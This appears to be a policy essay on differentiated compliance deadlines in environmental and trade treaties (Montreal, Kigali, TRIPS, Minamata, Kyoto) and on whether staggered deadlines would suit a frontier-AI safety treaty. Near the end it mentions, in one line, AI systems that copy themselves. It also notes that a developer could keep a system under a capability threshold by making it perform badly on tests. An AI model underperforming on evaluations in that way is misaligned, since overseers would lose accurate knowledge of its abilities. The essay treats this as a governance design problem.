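Qatar, one of the richest countries in the world, has until 2028 to freeze its use of HFCs, while Malawi, one of the poorest, had to do so in 2024. Whether that makes sense depends on what the extra time is for. Governments and lawyers have justified later deadlines as an inducement for reluctant states to join, as fairness to countries that caused little of the harm and still have basic needs to meet, and as help for countries that cannot comply sooner. Each justification favours different countries and implies a different point at which the extra time should end.

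### Three justifications

Lawyers discuss this question under the heading of common but differentiated responsibilities. Stone (2004), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, explains that all countries should cooperate against shared risks, such as a thinning ozone layer, but that some, ordinarily the rich, should carry more of the burden. The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a UN summit on environment and development, adopted the phrase. It is still used in climate talks and appears in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from November.

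The phrase leaves open who owes what to whom. Cullet, in *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law*, notes that the United States denied at Rio that the principle created any obligation for developed countries, and that those countries have never accepted a version based on past harm. Rajamani (2013), in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, a presentation to climate negotiators, argues that differences in countries' contributions to the problem and capacity to act justify easier terms in principle. She adds a practical reason, that more states will take part if their duties suit their circumstances. But she warns that easier terms can drive away the states that do not get them.

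If a delay is meant to persuade states to join, it should go to those that would otherwise refuse and whose absence would do real damage, regardless of their poverty or past restraint. Stone's notes give the example of Russia under the Kyoto Protocol, which could take effect only once countries with 55 per cent of developed countries' emissions had ratified it. The countries that had ratified accounted for 44 per cent and Russia for 17, so they offered it technical help to persuade it to join. A delay granted for this reason should end on the agreed date, even if the recipient grows rich before then or is still poor when it arrives.

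Fairness comes in two versions, which Cullet calls corrective and distributive justice. Corrective justice looks at past harm. Plein (2007) reports in *A Story between Success and Challenge* that developing countries argued in the ozone talks that it was inequitable to deny them the CFC technologies. Taken literally, this argument justifies a very long delay. Suppose people in rich countries each used 1 kilogram of CFCs a year for 30 years, and people in Ostrana used a twentieth as much. Ostrana is then 28.5 kilograms a head behind, and at the Protocol's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms a head a year, it would need 95 years to catch up. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay was a compromise and cannot have come from any calculation of equal shares.

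Under distributive justice, extra time depends on present need, so poor countries should get it whatever their history, until the gap in living standards has closed. Stone asks why the world should help the poor by exempting them from efficient environmental rules when it could give more aid instead. He acknowledges, however, that the United Nations, unlike a government, cannot raise taxes to pay for the aid. Cullet replies that international law will lose its legitimacy if it treats very unequal countries alike.

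The capacity argument favours giving more time to countries that lack the money, staff or equipment to comply, including some that did a lot of harm. Stone gives the example of the former Soviet states, which had emitted heavily but had little means of cleaning up. His notes also describe a similar domestic rule in California, which required drivers to repair cars that failed its emissions test but capped the bill at US$450, and at US$50 for the oldest cars. By this argument, a delay should end when the country can comply. More time alone may not make that possible, so the country also needs help.

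The table applies the three tests to four countries.

| Country | Reluctant, and important to the treaty | Low past use and basic needs to meet | Unable to comply on the ordinary dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| China in 1990 | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Malawi | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russia in 1995 | Partly | No | Yes |
| Qatar at Kigali | Partly | No | Probably not |

China passed all three tests in 1990, so nobody had to decide which one was the reason for its later deadline. Leaving this undecided became a problem later, when the tests no longer had the same result.

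Rajamani proposes that special treatment should end when it begins to defeat the treaty's purpose or when the differences that justified it have disappeared. She concedes that deciding which differences are relevant, and whether they have gone, is "a value-laden and subjective exercise". Cullet accepts in theory that special treatment could be temporary but argues that inequality has not fallen enough to end it. His evidence is the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 1980 and 2014 the average for the least developed group rose from 0.315 to 0.505, and for the most developed from 0.773 to 0.896. These figures support him less than he suggests, since the bottom group's average rose from 41 to 56 per cent of the top group's. But the remaining gap was large and, at that pace, would take decades more to close.

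### Rules for choosing the recipients

Rajamani distinguishes treaties that define the recipients by an objective test from those that list them. The Montreal Protocol used both a list of developing countries and a consumption threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person.

A numerical threshold spares the parties from arguing over each country. It can also discourage growth in use of the gas by giving countries near the line a reason to stay under it. But a country at 0.29 kilograms gets ten years while one at 0.31 gets nothing, and low use is a poor guide to capacity. The Montreal threshold also no longer separates countries, because it applied only to CFCs and halons, and since the phase-out every country uses far less than 0.3 kilograms of them. The only condition that still matters is that a party be a developing country, which is undefined. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing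 to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) counts 147 Article 5 countries, about three-quarters of all parties.

A good criterion is one that governments cannot manipulate. Stone reports the economist Timothy Swanson's argument that the stage of development meets this standard, because no government would keep its country poor to retain a privilege in a treaty. Someone must still decide which countries count as developed. In 2001 Armenia, Albania, Moldova and other countries asked the parties to the climate convention what "developing countries" meant, because the answer determined who received money and technology.

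A list of named countries removes that doubt, but it may be arbitrary from the start and it becomes outdated. Stone points out that under Kyoto, Greece and Portugal had emission targets while Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, all comparatively rich, had none.

With self-selection, countries choose their own group. Yang calls Kigali the first environmental agreement to set different obligations for self-selected groups of developing countries. Until then, developing countries had resisted arbitrary distinctions among themselves and accepted only established categories such as small islands and the least developed. Self-selection shows who wants more time, which is useful if the delay is an inducement to join, but not who needs it. Unless the later schedule has some drawback, it also does not show who would have refused the ordinary terms. At Kigali, Group 2's later dates came with a stricter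 final limit but also with wider access to conversion money. Had the parties offered later dates with less money, only countries that valued time more than money would have taken them.

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 goes further and lets every country set its own contribution. Cullet calls this self-defeating, because each country follows its own interest. He prefers individual terms agreed by all parties, as with the UN's budget, where the organisation assesses each member's capacity to pay. For environmental treaties, he would assess how vulnerable each country is and how well it can cope. China and Fiji had the same rank for human development when he wrote, but Fiji, a small island state facing rising seas, is in a very different position.

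Vulnerability is a better basis for allocating aid than for allocating extra time. Extra years to emit do not protect Fiji, which needs other countries to cut emissions sooner. Vulnerability can also be a poor guide to which countries need an inducement. Stone notes that fair-skinned people at high latitudes had the most to fear from ozone loss, so the Nordic countries, Canada and Australia pressed for a fast phase-out, while India and China, whose people were less vulnerable, held out for payment.

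The last option is to decide who gets more time by income, or by an existing category such as the UN's least developed countries. A UN committee reviews that list every three years, using income per head, health and education, and exposure to economic and environmental shocks. A country normally qualifies to leave after passing the thresholds at two reviews in a row, and then has several years to prepare. Eight had left by the end of 2024. Using income or a category like this is the most accurate way to reach countries that lack capacity, and giving them more time does little harm because they use little of most controlled substances. Their low use also means that this option brings in few of the states whose absence would matter.

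### Five ways to end a delay

Treaties differ as much in how special treatment ends as in who gets it. Two of the five cases in the table come from trade law, where the same questions arise.

| Treaty | Who got more time | Rule for the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, CFCs | Article 5 parties | Fixed date, 2010 | Nearly all stopped, apart from temporary exemptions for inhalers |
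| TRIPS agreement | Least developed countries | Date that the members can renew without limit | Moved from 2006 to 2013, 2021 and 2034 |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement | Developing countries | Dates that each country chooses, with assistance | Roughly three-quarters of all members' commitments in effect by early 2023 |
| Minamata Convention | Any party that registers | Five years, renewable once | First product exemptions ran to 2025, with a final limit of 2030 |
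| Kyoto Protocol | Developing countries | None | China, India and Brazil never took a target |

The Fund's money and the factory closures helped the 2010 CFC deadline hold. The date was also hard to move because the limit applied unless the parties agreed to change it.

World Trade Organization members have repeatedly extended the deadline for the least developed countries to comply with TRIPS, the organization's agreement on patents, copyright and other intellectual property. Under the original timetable, as Cullet sets it out, developed countries had to comply by 1 January 1996, developing countries by 2000 and the least developed by 2006. The members moved the 2006 deadline to 2013, then to 2021, and in June 2021 to July 2034, more than 38 years after the date for developed countries. Medicines have a separate extension, to 2033.

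The agreement's wording explains much of this. It says that the responsible council "shall" grant an extension when a least developed country makes a reasoned request, so the burden falls on anyone who wants to keep the deadline. These countries also have no intermediate steps to meet. In 2005 the members required them not to weaken the protection they already gave, but relaxed this requirement in 2013. Other members also lose little from extensions, because the countries concerned are small markets.

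Whether the renewals count as failure depends on the purpose of the delay. Cullet thinks they show a growing recognition that the poorest countries have little to gain from TRIPS, and on that view the original deadline was the mistake. But a transition period is meant to bring countries closer to complying, and the renewals did not do that. The only firm end is graduation from the UN's list of least developed countries, when a country loses the extension whatever its expiry date.

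**Self-chosen dates.** The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, commits members to simpler customs procedures. Each developing country sorts the measures into those it will apply at once, those it will apply after a delay, and those it will apply after a delay and with outside help. It chooses the dates and says what help it needs, and donors report on the help they are providing. A country that will miss a date must warn the other members in advance. It can then extend the deadline by up to 18 months without their agreement, or by up to three years if it is among the least developed countries. If it still lacks the capacity to apply a measure after that, the measure does not bind it until it has that capacity.

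This design fits the capacity argument, and the result is respectable, although the figure in the table rests on members' own notifications and the least developed countries lag well behind. Self-chosen dates probably worked here because the obligation benefits the country that carries it out. Faster customs clearance lowers costs for that country's own traders, so it has less reason to choose a distant date than a country asked to give up a cheap gas to protect the ozone layer.

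**Registered exemptions.** The Minamata Convention of 2013, which controls mercury, set a 2020 phase-out date for most of the products it first listed, such as certain batteries, lamps and thermometers. Any state could register for more time when it joined if it explained why. An exemption lasts five years, the parties can extend it once for up to five more, and none may continue beyond ten years after the original date. When India ratified in 2018, it registered exemptions to keep mercury products and processes until 2025.

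China and India had also disagreed in those negotiations, but according to Yang this did not lead to separate treatment in the treaty. The exemption was open to rich and poor countries alike, so the parties never had to decide which countries were developing. Governments had to request it for each product and be listed on a public register, which gives some protection against countries taking time they do not need.

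Kyoto's targets for 2008 to 2012 covered only developed countries, and the protocol set no date, income level or emissions level at which developing countries would have to take on targets. President George W. Bush objected in 2001 that it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and the United States never ratified it. His objection looks like the resentment that Rajamani describes, but the exemption may not have been decisive, since Stone doubts that the Bush administration would have signed on any terms.

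The missing end date blocked the next step. Stone records that at the 2002 climate talks, Samoa's delegate complained that one side said it could not act alone and the other said it could not accept obligations. Japan, Russia and Canada took no target for the second period, from 2013, and the Paris Agreement then replaced the division. A country with no end date has nothing to prepare for, and any later proposal to include it looks like a new demand instead of the next step in an old agreement.

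Judges can also end special treatment. WITA, an American trade association, describes a case in which WTO members challenged import restrictions that India defended under the rules for developing countries. India lost because the restrictions were no longer warranted. The tribunal could reach that ruling because the rules tied the privilege to a condition it could check, pressure on a country's foreign reserves. Article 5's condition that a country be developing gives a tribunal almost nothing to check.

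### Should China still count as a developing country?

Graduation is the loss of special treatment once a state no longer meets the criteria for it. The Montreal Protocol has no procedure for making a country graduate. Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus and Romania left the Article 5 list between 2000 and 2007, but all four asked to leave as part of joining the European Union. China has not asked, and it was still an Article 5 party in late 2026.

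The dispute comes mostly from the United States. On 21 September 2022 the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment and voted 96–0 that China was not a developing country and that the UN should not treat it as one, according to IR Insider's *US Politicians Question China's Status As A "Developing Country"*. Cooling Post, a trade news site, reported that the demand would go to the UN before that November's meeting of the parties, but China's status did not change.

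*Forcing the UN's Hand on China*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, objects that China has an extra decade to phase down HFCs and so will have plentiful supplies long after the United States does. It also objects that China can draw on the Multilateral Fund, to which the United States contributes. China's first and last cuts do both come about ten years after the American ones. US law now requires the State Department to request China's reclassification, and in a later piece, *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties*, the Institute calls for the United States to withhold its money until the UN agrees. The Institute had lobbied against ratifying the Kigali Amendment at all, so it objects to more than China's place in it. Withholding contributions would also hurt the 146 other Article 5 countries.

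A stronger argument against China's status does not depend on hostility to the treaty. China dominates the manufacture of cooling equipment, and Cullet describes it as one of the main donors to the poorest African countries. A country that finances development elsewhere can presumably pay to convert its own factories. In 2025 Tina Birmpili, head of the Multilateral Fund's secretariat, told a Chinese audience that the country's industry was "shaping markets at a global level", according to China Daily. She meant it as praise, but it also implies that a slower timetable for China slows the change everywhere.

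One argument for letting China keep its Article 5 status is that it accepted the Group 1 dates as an Article 5 party. If others can take such terms back later, the next country will trust them less. China would also be the first party to lose the status at another's request, so other developing countries would wonder who was next. China can also point out that it is still on the OECD's list of countries eligible for development aid, which countries leave only after three years in a row above the World Bank's high-income line. It has a reasonable claim on past harm too, since developed countries used HFCs at about four times its rate per person as recently as 2014.

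Immediate graduation would also be impractical. If the parties applied the developed countries' percentages to China's existing baseline, China could use 543 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year now, 29 per cent less than it used in 2023. From 2029 it could use 271 million tonnes, 65 per cent less than in 2023. The cuts would be deeper if the baseline were also changed to 2011–2013, the years used for developed countries. China would either breach its obligations immediately or leave the treaty.

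China's recent decision at the WTO shows that a country can keep developing-country status while giving up claims to new benefits. In September 2025, *China gives up WTO developing country status in face of U.S. tariffs* (Moritsugu and Keaten, 2025) reported that China would no longer seek the special treatment that WTO agreements give developing countries. Despite the headline, China kept the status. It has made no such offer on climate, where the label is also a sticking point because developed states are supposed to provide US$100 billion a year to help poorer ones (Fortune, 2025). China Kennisnetwerk (2025), a Dutch research network, found that China still insists on developing-country status in climate talks while Europe increasingly sees it as an economic superpower, and that this hinders cooperation even where their interests agree.

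Article 5 status combines a later timetable, a claim on the Fund and exemption from contributing to it. The parties could treat these separately. The case for ending the financial benefits is strongest, because it rests on ability to pay, and the UAE already keeps the later dates without drawing on the Fund. The 1990 text also encourages contributions from countries that do not have to make them. The case for ending the later dates is weaker, because China agreed in return for them. If other governments want China to cut HFCs sooner, they would do better to negotiate a faster schedule for the whole of Group 1, as they did for HCFCs in 2007. That would also deal with the surplus in China's allowance, which reclassifying China would not.

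### What deadlines that hold have in common

The most important of the features shared by deadlines that have held is that they stay in force if the parties fail to agree on a change. This is the rule under the Montreal Protocol, where the Group 2 freeze stood after the 2024 review. Under TRIPS, by contrast, a reasoned request is enough to postpone the date, and Kyoto had no deadline to postpone.

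Smaller steps before the final one also help, since they show early whether a country is on course. The Ozone Secretariat reported in October 2026 that almost all parties had met their first HFC targets, including developing countries whose final step is about twenty years away. TRIPS had no such steps for the least developed countries, so at each deadline they faced the whole change at once. Money or technical help before the deadline and a cap on renewals also matter.

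The evidence for this list is thin. It comes from five treaties, and the most clearly successful one had nearly all the features at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The Protocol's later deadlines for HCFCs and HFCs are not independent tests, because they rely on the same fund, the same committee and many of the same officials. The treaties also cover different subjects, from CFCs made in a few dozen factories to TRIPS rules that every court and patent office in a country has to apply. Governments may also accept firm dates mainly when they expect to meet them, in which case the firm date reflects an easy task and did not cause the success.

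The Minamata Convention may help to separate these explanations, because its final limits are firm but it has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. The last exemptions for products due to be phased out in 2020 must end by 2030. For funding, the convention relies on the Global Environment Facility and a small voluntary programme.

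## Could later deadlines work for AI safety obligations?

No binding worldwide agreement limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), so states do not yet have obligations of this kind to postpone. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The UN already holds an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a place to exchange practices and review evidence, with no role in drafting treaties.

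Narrower efforts have not gone much further. The Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the building of powerful systems. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The mechanism was not yet working two months later, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In November the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that the text leaves open whether the accord will be binding.

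If governments negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, they will have to decide whether to offer some states more time to comply, as the ozone negotiators did.

### Proposals with stages or tiers

Most proposals for such a treaty rely on a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers train an AI system by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations to adjust the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. More operations tend to produce a more capable system, and they require large quantities of expensive chips that inspectors can count. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. They recommend a "conditional" treaty, under which public AI safety institutes would audit any system above the threshold during training, and governments would have to pause the work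 if the institutes found an unacceptable risk.

One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop work on systems far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. All parties would have the same 120 days after the treaty took effect to register their larger groups of AI chips and move them to monitored sites. The limit would constrain developers immediately, since they had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

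Scher and colleagues also sketch a six-stage path to this treaty, as one possibility rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and confidential exchanges of information. They would then test ways of checking how each other's chips are working before bringing the full limits into force with other countries. The two leading countries would go first, much as developed countries did with CFCs, but the deadline for the full limits would be the same for everyone.

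Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, proposes tiered rules based on what an AI system can do. A binding core would cover only the loss of human control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to systems that used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in training and also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports, and would keep full discretion over everything else. He models this on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators agreed extra rules only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. To win over countries without frontier developers, he offers access to open models and shared computing centres, but not later deadlines.

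Cai and Guan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, come closer to a differentiated schedule in *The Differentiated Global South*. They want countries with little regulatory capacity, such as Pacific island states, to begin with basic data protection, rules for government purchases and staff training. These countries would then set up shared testing arrangements, and leave the evaluation of AI models and the rules for high-risk systems until last. The phases have no dates, and they set the order of a country's domestic rules, not its treaty obligations.

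The European Union's AI Act shows how legislators can stagger deadlines by type of duty rather than by state. The Act took effect in August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2027. In July 2026 an amending law moved these last two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review, an American legal news site. The amendment took effect six days before the August 2026 deadline.

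The postponement gave everyone extra time, and the Act sets the same dates for all states, including Bulgaria and Germany. The order of the dates is still useful evidence, because the simple prohibitions came first and stayed in place, while the postponed duties depended on technical standards that companies were still waiting for.

### Five conditions that CFCs met

AI meets few of the conditions that limited the harm from the ozone treaty's ten-year delay. The damage from CFCs built up slowly, the countries with extra time used few CFCs at first, substitutes were likely to get cheaper, officials could measure a baseline, and little production moved to exempt countries.

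Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, so another year of CFC use in a small country added only slightly to the damage. Some harms from AI, such as the loss of office jobs, may build up in the same way. The harms that worry treaty writers most would not, because a single system could do the damage if it helped someone make a biological weapon or if its developers lost control of it.

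*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) contrasts ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear, with AI development, which is fast and exponential. Governments therefore had time to agree on ozone research in 1985 and leave the limits until 1987. Finke thinks an AI agreement should set limits from the start and use research to decide when states can relax them. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will find this less persuasive, and experts disagree widely about the odds.

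On the second condition, most countries are in a better position than developing countries were with CFCs. Camelli and de Mooij, citing a UN agency, write that more than 150 countries have no major computing hub for AI. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres of all kinds in Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States.

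China is the exception. It would have a claim to extra time if negotiators copied the Montreal Protocol's treatment of developing countries, but it is second only to the United States in AI. Finke assumes that its best models are about seven months behind the American ones. Giving extra time to countries with a small share is also riskier than it was with CFCs. A country with 1 per cent of the world's CFC use could do about 1 per cent of the damage, but that share of the world's AI chips might still be enough to train a dangerous system.

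A company that waited to give up CFCs could hope for a cheaper replacement. Under an AI treaty, companies would comply by testing systems, guarding them and sometimes not building them. Testing and guarding may well become cheaper as methods improve, but building the restricted systems also becomes cheaper over time, which makes the limit easier to break. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

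The fourth condition, a measurable baseline, holds only in part. Officials can count chips and operations, and *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But a given number of operations produces a more capable system every year, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone whenever someone releases it. A fixed limit, set as a percentage of past computing power, would therefore allow more dangerous systems each year. If the baseline years were still to come, states would also have a reason to buy extra chips to raise their baselines, much as some Chinese companies hurried to build HFC plants.

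The last condition is the hardest to meet. A company can rent computers in another country over the internet and copy a finished system across a border as a file. Training needs chips, buildings and electricity, which slows any move. But according to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the quickest plan for a much larger one allows twelve months. A grace period of several years would leave ample time to relocate.

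Chip exporters could prevent some of this leakage. VOA reported that the United States and nine partners agreed in November 2026 to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners include India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which all have the later Kigali schedule for HFCs. Any of the three could probably attract large data centres if an AI treaty gave it a later schedule too.

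### What four or ten years would mean

The ozone agreements used gaps of four years (Kigali) and ten years (Montreal). One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete by itself, based on how long a skilled person would take. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that one version of this measure was doubling every 4.2 months, which the table rounds to four. The table's last column starts from a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today and applies the threefold yearly fall in the operations needed.

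| Length of delay | Doublings | Length of task, compared with the start | Operations needed to match today's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 years (Kigali) | 12 | 4,096 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 years (Montreal) | 30 | about 1 billion times | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

If a system can initially do tasks that take a person one working day, after 12 doublings it could do tasks that take a person about 16 years. After 30 doublings, the figure would be more than four million years, which has no practical meaning.

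In the last column, after ten years, matching today's system would take fewer operations than the 10²² at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025, could do that work in a little over a day at full speed. The treaty's inspectors would then have to monitor machines that a small company could afford.

These trends may not continue. Developers have trained larger systems partly by spending more each year, and money, chips and electricity cannot keep multiplying at the same rate. Tests also use well-defined tasks, so a doubled score need not mean a system is twice as useful or dangerous. Gains in efficiency come unevenly. Scher and colleagues report that one invention, the transformer design behind most current systems, reduced the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.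 Another such invention could come at any time, or not for a decade.

The general conclusion would hold even if the trend were much slower. If task length doubled only once a year, it would still grow 16-fold during a four-year delay and about a thousandfold during a ten-year one.

A treaty would change the trend. If the United States and China stopped training larger systems, countries in a grace period could no longer follow close behind them and would have to make more of the advances themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a four-year grace period for any country with serious AI developers could outlast the benefit of the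 others' restraint.

Countries without such developers could also use other people's systems. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, or roughly one doubling. A country in its grace period could therefore work with nearly the best systems in the world without training one, unless the treaty also covered publication. Nobody can recall a model once people have copies. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using published models, and would ban only further training on them above 10²³ operations.

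### Which duties could wait

An AI treaty would probably contain several duties, and delaying some would do more harm than delaying others. The table applies to a country that has no large AI developers when it joins.

| Duty | Effect if this country starts late | Could it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting chips and large training runs | Others lack figures from a country with little to report | Yes, apart from a basic declaration |
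| Notifying other states of incidents | A warning may arrive late | Yes, apart from an emergency contact |
| Setting up a national testing body | Foreign or regional bodies can do the tests | Yes |
| Auditing developers | There are few or none to audit | Yes, until one arrives |
| Keeping model weights secure | A thief can copy a system once and keep it | No |
| Limiting the most dangerous training | One run could produce what the treaty exists to prevent | No |

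The duties that could wait need trained staff and new institutions, which take years to build. Camelli and de Mooij note that many states cannot test AI systems for safety. Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, puts the annual budget of the UK's testing institute at almost US$90 million. Few poor countries could spend that much, so Scholefield and colleagues point to regional institutes as a way to support them. Cai and Guan suggest training at least three to five certified technical regulators in each of the least developed countries within three years, which shows how few these countries have now.

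Extra time for these duties would also do little harm to other countries. Delays under the Montreal Protocol let countries release more ozone-depleting gas, but a country with no AI systems to test adds no danger by going another year without a testing institute.

The same delay would be much harder to justify for the United States and China, the two leading countries. Lee and Hedlin point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing body has a budget of only US$15 million, though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025. China has wide powers over its companies but spreads oversight of AI across several ministries and agencies. If the two governments opened an incident hotline tomorrow, neither would be receiving the information it needed to share. The obstacle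 in the United States is political, and more time would not remove it.

Some audit methods are also not ready. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could soon require audits of a company's information security and management, since other dangerous industries already have them. Tests of what a model can do are less reliable, because rewording a question can change the result. The UK's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Negotiators could reasonably give every party a later date for detailed testing standards, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, as long as a simpler duty applied in the meantime.

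Security deadlines could not be postponed in the same way. A company may keep copies of its model in several countries so that customers there get quick answers, and a thief needs to break into only the least protected site. The stolen copy would still work after the host country's grace period ended. However, the treaty could make each developer's home government responsible for security, and that government could forbid its companies to store weights anywhere that fell short of the standard. The host country could then take several years to write its own law without creating a weak point.

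A duty to register chips falls between the two groups. Counting imports can be difficult, as Nigeria found with HFCs, but a few hundred AI chips are much easier to register than several million. Scher and colleagues' 120-day limit may therefore be hardest to meet for the countries with the most chips, though they also have the most staff to do the work.

### More time, or one start date

Stauffacher notes that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He expects most nations to reject a binding regime if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. It matters whether these nations join because an AI company could move to almost any country with enough electricity and a willing government. If a few extra years for paperwork persuaded fifty more governments to join, and so to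 accept the limits on training, the delay would be worthwhile for the other parties.

Cai and Guan argue that countries that do not yet enforce basic data protection would comply in name only, because their few trained officials would be busy filling in forms. The ozone record supports this, since many developing countries struggled at first even to report their figures.

Poorer countries also have a claim to later deadlines on grounds of fairness. American and Chinese companies did most to create the risk, and a limit on training would let them keep the powerful models they already had while other countries gave up the chance to build their own. India and China made much the same complaint about CFCs in the 1980s.

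These are good reasons for a later start on reports, audits and institutions, but poor ones for a later start on the training limits. Most of the countries with the best claim to a delay have no large data centre, so they lose almost nothing this year by promising not to train a system with 10²⁶ operations. Extra time would be valuable only to a government or company that meant to use it for training, which would be dangerous. CFCs were different, because poor countries benefited from ten more years of cheap refrigerators.

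Countries that accept the limits without delay could still ask for something in return, such as money or access to AI. Stauffacher draws on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the others promised to share peaceful technology. Many governments in the Global South think that promise was poorly kept, so he wants access to AI to be funded and to come early. But a regional computing centre large enough to serve many countries might also be large enough to train a dangerous system, so inspectors would have to monitor it like any other.

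Rivalry between the leading countries also favours a single start date. The United States already disputes China's status as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, and its negotiators would be very unlikely to give China four more years in a field where Chinese developers are close behind. Stauffacher argues that rivals can more easily accept rules based on what a system can do rather than who built it, because such rules apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers.

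The main objection to a common core is that the governments with the most to lose would all have to accept it at once. The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard that is, since any one state can block a proposal under their consensus rule. A differentiated schedule let the ozone negotiators start without everyone agreeing to the same dates. But it worked because the largest producers of CFCs went first, and the largest producers of AI are the United States and China. Giving other countries later dates would not make either of them more willing to start.

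Market pressure might work for AI safety obligations. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members admit AI products only from companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar suggestion in November, according to dpa-AFX. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising inducements. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade measures with money.

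Limits that start on the same date for every party could also end on the same date. Finke recommends that they expire after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing them or extend the agreement by two years. An expiry date makes it easier for a cautious government to sign. But developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last years preparing for a race, which is similar to the problem before a freeze.

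### Deadlines that depend on computing power or capability

Negotiators could also tie some duties to a set level of AI activity instead of a date, so that a duty begins when a country or company reaches that level. A country with little AI activity would then have as much time as it needed, and its special treatment would end once it reached the threshold, without anyone having to decide which countries were still developing.

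Computing power is the easiest threshold to measure, but the same amount of computing produces more capable models over time. If the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold a year, they fall tenfold in about two years, so a threshold set ten times too high works like a two-year delay for everyone. Published proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ operations, a gap equal to more than twelve years of progress at that rate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Stauffacher's binding core would start at ten to a hundred times that level.

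The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for a review at least once a year and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This would allow far faster changes than the Montreal Protocol, whose parties usually meet once a year, but it would give each of the two countries a veto.

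Lowering the threshold brings in more countries and smaller computers, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor machines in ordinary offices and homes. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would be wrong in any case, so they would also restrict research into more efficient training. That restriction would be more intrusive than anything in the ozone treaties, which never limited what chemists could study.

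A line based on capability would match the danger more closely. Finke's examples are a system that can copy itself without help, do a large part of the intellectual work that people do today, or carry out cyber attacks at a certain level. Finke also warns that nobody has a definition of these levels that would withstand deliberate gaming. A developer could stay under the line by making its system do badly on the tests. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before it is trained, so the duty would begin only once the dangerous system existed. Capability tests could still decide when a company must tighten its security or hold back a release.

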